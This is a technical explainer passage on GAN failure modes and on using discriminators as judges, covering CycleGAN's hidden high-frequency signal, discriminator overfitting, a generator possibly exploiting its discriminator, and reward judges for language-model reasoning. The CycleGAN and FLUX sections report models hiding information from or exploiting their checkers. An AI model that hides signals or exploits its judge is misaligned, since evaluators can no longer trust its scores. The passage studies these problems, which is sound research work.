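Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that reconstructed photographs had details that the generated maps didn't appear to contain. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, even though the map showed the roof as solid grey. When they amplified local contrast in the generated map, they found fine variation in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this extra signal.

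They then damaged the generated maps to see what the reconstruction depended on. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels changed the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as far stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect. The reconstruction therefore depended on a faint, high-frequency signal rather than on the visible map.

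The map discriminator was trained throughout to tell generated maps from real ones, and it could in principle have used the hidden signal to do so. Chu and colleagues did not examine the discriminator, so it may have failed to detect the signal, or the reconstruction loss may have outweighed the discriminator's gradient. The second generator also made the signal easier to hide, because as training went on it needed an ever fainter pattern to produce a given photograph.

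Because of the hidden signal, a low reconstruction loss was no longer evidence that the visible map matched the photograph, although the maps looked no worse. The signal also left $G$ open to attack, since a faint pattern added to almost any map could make $G$ produce a photograph of the attacker's choice. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, but they did not test this. Adding slight noise to the intermediate image, or compressing it, is an easy way to check other systems for the same problem.

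### Too few real examples

With a small training set, a discriminator can memorise the real images and reject everything else, however realistic. The limited-capacity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to training sets too large for the discriminator to memorise. In one of Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments on handwritten digits, the discriminator's score had a narrow peak at each training image and was nearly flat elsewhere. The generator got almost no gradient in the flat regions, and its outputs became less varied. A gradient penalty ten times as strong widened the peaks.

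Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, reported that such overfitting typically makes training diverge. To counter this, they randomly alter the images before passing them to the discriminator. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes a pipeline of 18 transformations, each applied with probability $p$ to both real and generated images. The method adjusts $p$ during training according to how badly the discriminator is overfitting.

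The generator may learn to produce altered images. Suppose the real images are all upright and one transformation, applied with probability $p$, picks a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. At $p=0.8$, the share of real images that are still upright is $0.2+0.8\times\tfrac14=0.4$, and each other orientation has a share of 0.2. If the generator produced sideways images, sideways would be the most common orientation after the transformation, and the discriminator could detect the difference. At $p=1$, all four orientations are equally common however the generator's images are oriented, so the discriminator can no longer correct them.

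With this method, Karras and colleagues got good results from only a few thousand images, often matching StyleGAN2, a leading generator of the time, with about a tenth of the data. On CIFAR-10 they improved the record FID from 5.59 to 2.42, so even that dataset had been small enough to cause overfitting. The MetricGAN discriminator that predicted PESQ badly on unfamiliar recordings probably had a similar problem.

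Altering images can't supply variety that the collection lacks. In *The Domain Is a Residue*, Deixelberger and Steinberger (2026) trained a system to remove fog from street scenes, but the trees were bare in the foggy photographs and had summer foliage in most of the clear ones. Their system and a rival both added leaves to the trees. When one of the two collections contained a few dozen frames or a single scene, their system sometimes replaced the whole scene.

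### When the discriminator is too strong

Deixelberger and Steinberger's recipe also shows how a discriminator can overpower a generator. They train a small network of 2.9 million weights to adjust an image's DINOv2 features, and a frozen decoder turns the result into a picture. One discriminator uses a frozen DINOv2 with a small trained head, and the other is a patch discriminator trained from scratch. Each picture contains many patches, so the patch discriminator has many training examples and little to memorise.

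Without intervention, the patch discriminator overpowered the generator. A penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images prevented this. Lowering its learning rate did not, nor did spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. The paper gives no measurements for the failed attempts, so this is a report of practical experience more than an experiment.

It is still a little surprising, because the same kind of penalty failed in Huang and colleagues' StackedMNIST experiment. A likely reason is that Deixelberger and Steinberger's network initially passes the features through unchanged, so its first pictures already resemble real ones, unlike the first images on StackedMNIST. A penalty at real images also restrains the discriminator near them, where these first pictures lie.

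The recipe keeps the patch discriminator because the colours drifted about three times as much without it, though removing it would have been simpler. It also trains this discriminator on a pool of the last 50 generated pictures, so short replay buffers remain in use despite the early doubts about them.

### Did FLUX.1-dev exploit its discriminator?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *FAIL* that the open image generator FLUX.1-dev, while being tuned, exploited a discriminator built on a pretrained vision network. They trained FLUX.1-dev to imitate 13,000 images from a Google model and compared three discriminators that trained alongside it. One put small trained heads on features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Another started from FLUX.1-dev itself, and the third from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. The table shows scores on a prompt-following benchmark and scores from HPSv3,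 a preference model.

| Discriminator | Prompt score, trained with gradient | HPSv3, trained with gradient | Prompt score, trained on scores only | HPSv3, trained on scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

When the generator received the discriminator's gradient, DINOv3 did worst on both measures and on three of the paper's four overall. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because DINOv3 can't read the prompt and its smaller capacity makes its gradient easier to exploit, but they didn't test either explanation. The DINOv3 run also beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all four measures, so the results don't establish that DINOv3 was exploited. Mao and colleagues used a small trained head on a frozen DINOv2 and got images that experts preferred.

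In the longer runs, training on scores alone improved the images faster at first but collapsed after about 450 steps, while training with the gradient was still improving them at 2,000 steps.

In a more useful comparison from the same paper, Ma and colleagues trained a reward model on the Google images and FLUX.1-dev's own outputs, then optimised the generator against it. The reward rose, but the prompt score fell from 59.76 after 50 steps to 57.97 after 400. With the discriminator that kept training, the prompt score reached 62.17 after 400 steps and 63.38 after 800. Both judges were trained on the same reference images, unlike the frozen and retrained versions of PickScore that Mao and colleagues compared. The measures are all automatic, but the results are good evidence that continued training matters.

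### Stabilisers for reasoning rewards

Language-model researchers have borrowed several of these remedies. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge on worked solutions to mathematics, science and medical questions and used it to reward a language model's own solutions. Their method has three stabilisers:

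- A replay buffer holds the 50 most recent batches, and the judge trains on a mixture of them.
- The judge gets three updates for each update of the policy, because the researchers thought one would leave it undertrained.
- The reward for each word piece, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, cannot go beyond fixed limits. With limits of -5 and 5, for instance, a judge's confidence above about 99.3% earns nothing extra.

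Fanconi and colleagues tested only the clipping limits separately. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 58% without limits and between 52% and 58% with five different settings, so clipping brought no measurable gain once the other two stabilisers were in place. The researchers did not remove the replay buffer or vary the number of judge updates, so the contribution of each is unknown.

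The full recipe did not guarantee stability either. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% on GSM8K when the judge scored only the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Supervised training on the same solutions gave 70.1%. The new method beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three scoring schemes for each combination.

Better labels made a much clearer difference. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the researchers first labelled every expert solution positive and every policy solution negative, as for an ordinary discriminator, and accuracy was 31%. When they also labelled the policy's solutions positive if the final answer matched the expert's, accuracy rose to 56%. The judge could separate the original groups by style, but the new labels put both styles among the positive examples. The new labels help partly because an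 expert's answer to a school mathematics problem is nearly always right, so matching it comes close to checking correctness.

### Using the judge after training

After training, an engineer might want to filter the generator's outputs with the discriminator, which has already trained on many of them. An ideal discriminator would allow this through discriminator rejection sampling. Since $D^*=p/(p+q)$, the ratio $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equals $p/q$, which is how much more common an output is among real examples than among generated ones. The method keeps each output with probability proportional to that ratio.

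Suppose 90% of real photographs are sharp and 10% blurred, while the generator's images are 60% sharp and 40% blurred. The ratio of the real share to the generated share is $0.9/0.6=1.5$ for sharp images and $0.1/0.4=0.25$ for blurred ones. A filter that keeps every sharp image and $0.25/1.5=\tfrac16$ of the blurred ones keeps $0.6+0.4\times\tfrac16\approx0.667$ of all the images, and $0.6/0.667\approx90\%$ of those are sharp. The kept images now have the same share of blurred ones as the real photographs, so the filter can only help where training failed to match them.

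Real discriminators can be far from this ideal. Thanh-Tung and Tran tracked how discriminators scored the same generated digits from update 10,000 to update 200,000. An ordinary GAN's discriminator was so erratic that the scores depended mostly on when training stopped. With a zero-slope penalty, the scores were much steadier and stayed below 0.5, so the discriminator still recognised the old digits as generated, but this doesn't show that it could rank them by quality. The discriminator that Ding and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with human ratings.

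The best evidence in favour comes from Fanconi and colleagues' judges. The trained model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and picking the one with the highest reward beat picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, though some gains were tiny. The largest gain, from 38.4% to 55.7%, was for the Qwen2.5 model whose training had gone badly. Judges trained with other models or on other subjects also helped to choose among solutions from a supervised Qwen2.5, with gains of 1.9 to 13.0 points across all 18 combinations. With more candidates, taking the most common answer became increasingly competitive with picking the highest reward, and counting each answer as a vote weighted by its reward worked best overall.

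These judges had learned partly from whether answers matched. With ordinary discriminator labels, the judge scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 62% of the time. Adding answer matching raised this to 77%, and also adding deliberately corrupted expert solutions raised it to 85%. A judge trained only to tell real data from generated data may still contain useful features. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their discriminator's internal features and found that the rotation task made those features better for recognising objects. But training such a classifier requires new labels, and the classifier doesn't use the discriminator's own score.

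After training, a judge is worth trying as a filter for its own generator's outputs if its training labels reflected quality and a sample of human ratings confirms its ranking. Its score is not a reliable test of whether training succeeded, because the generator was trained to raise it. The score is also unsuitable for comparing generators, because it depends on which generator the discriminator trained against.
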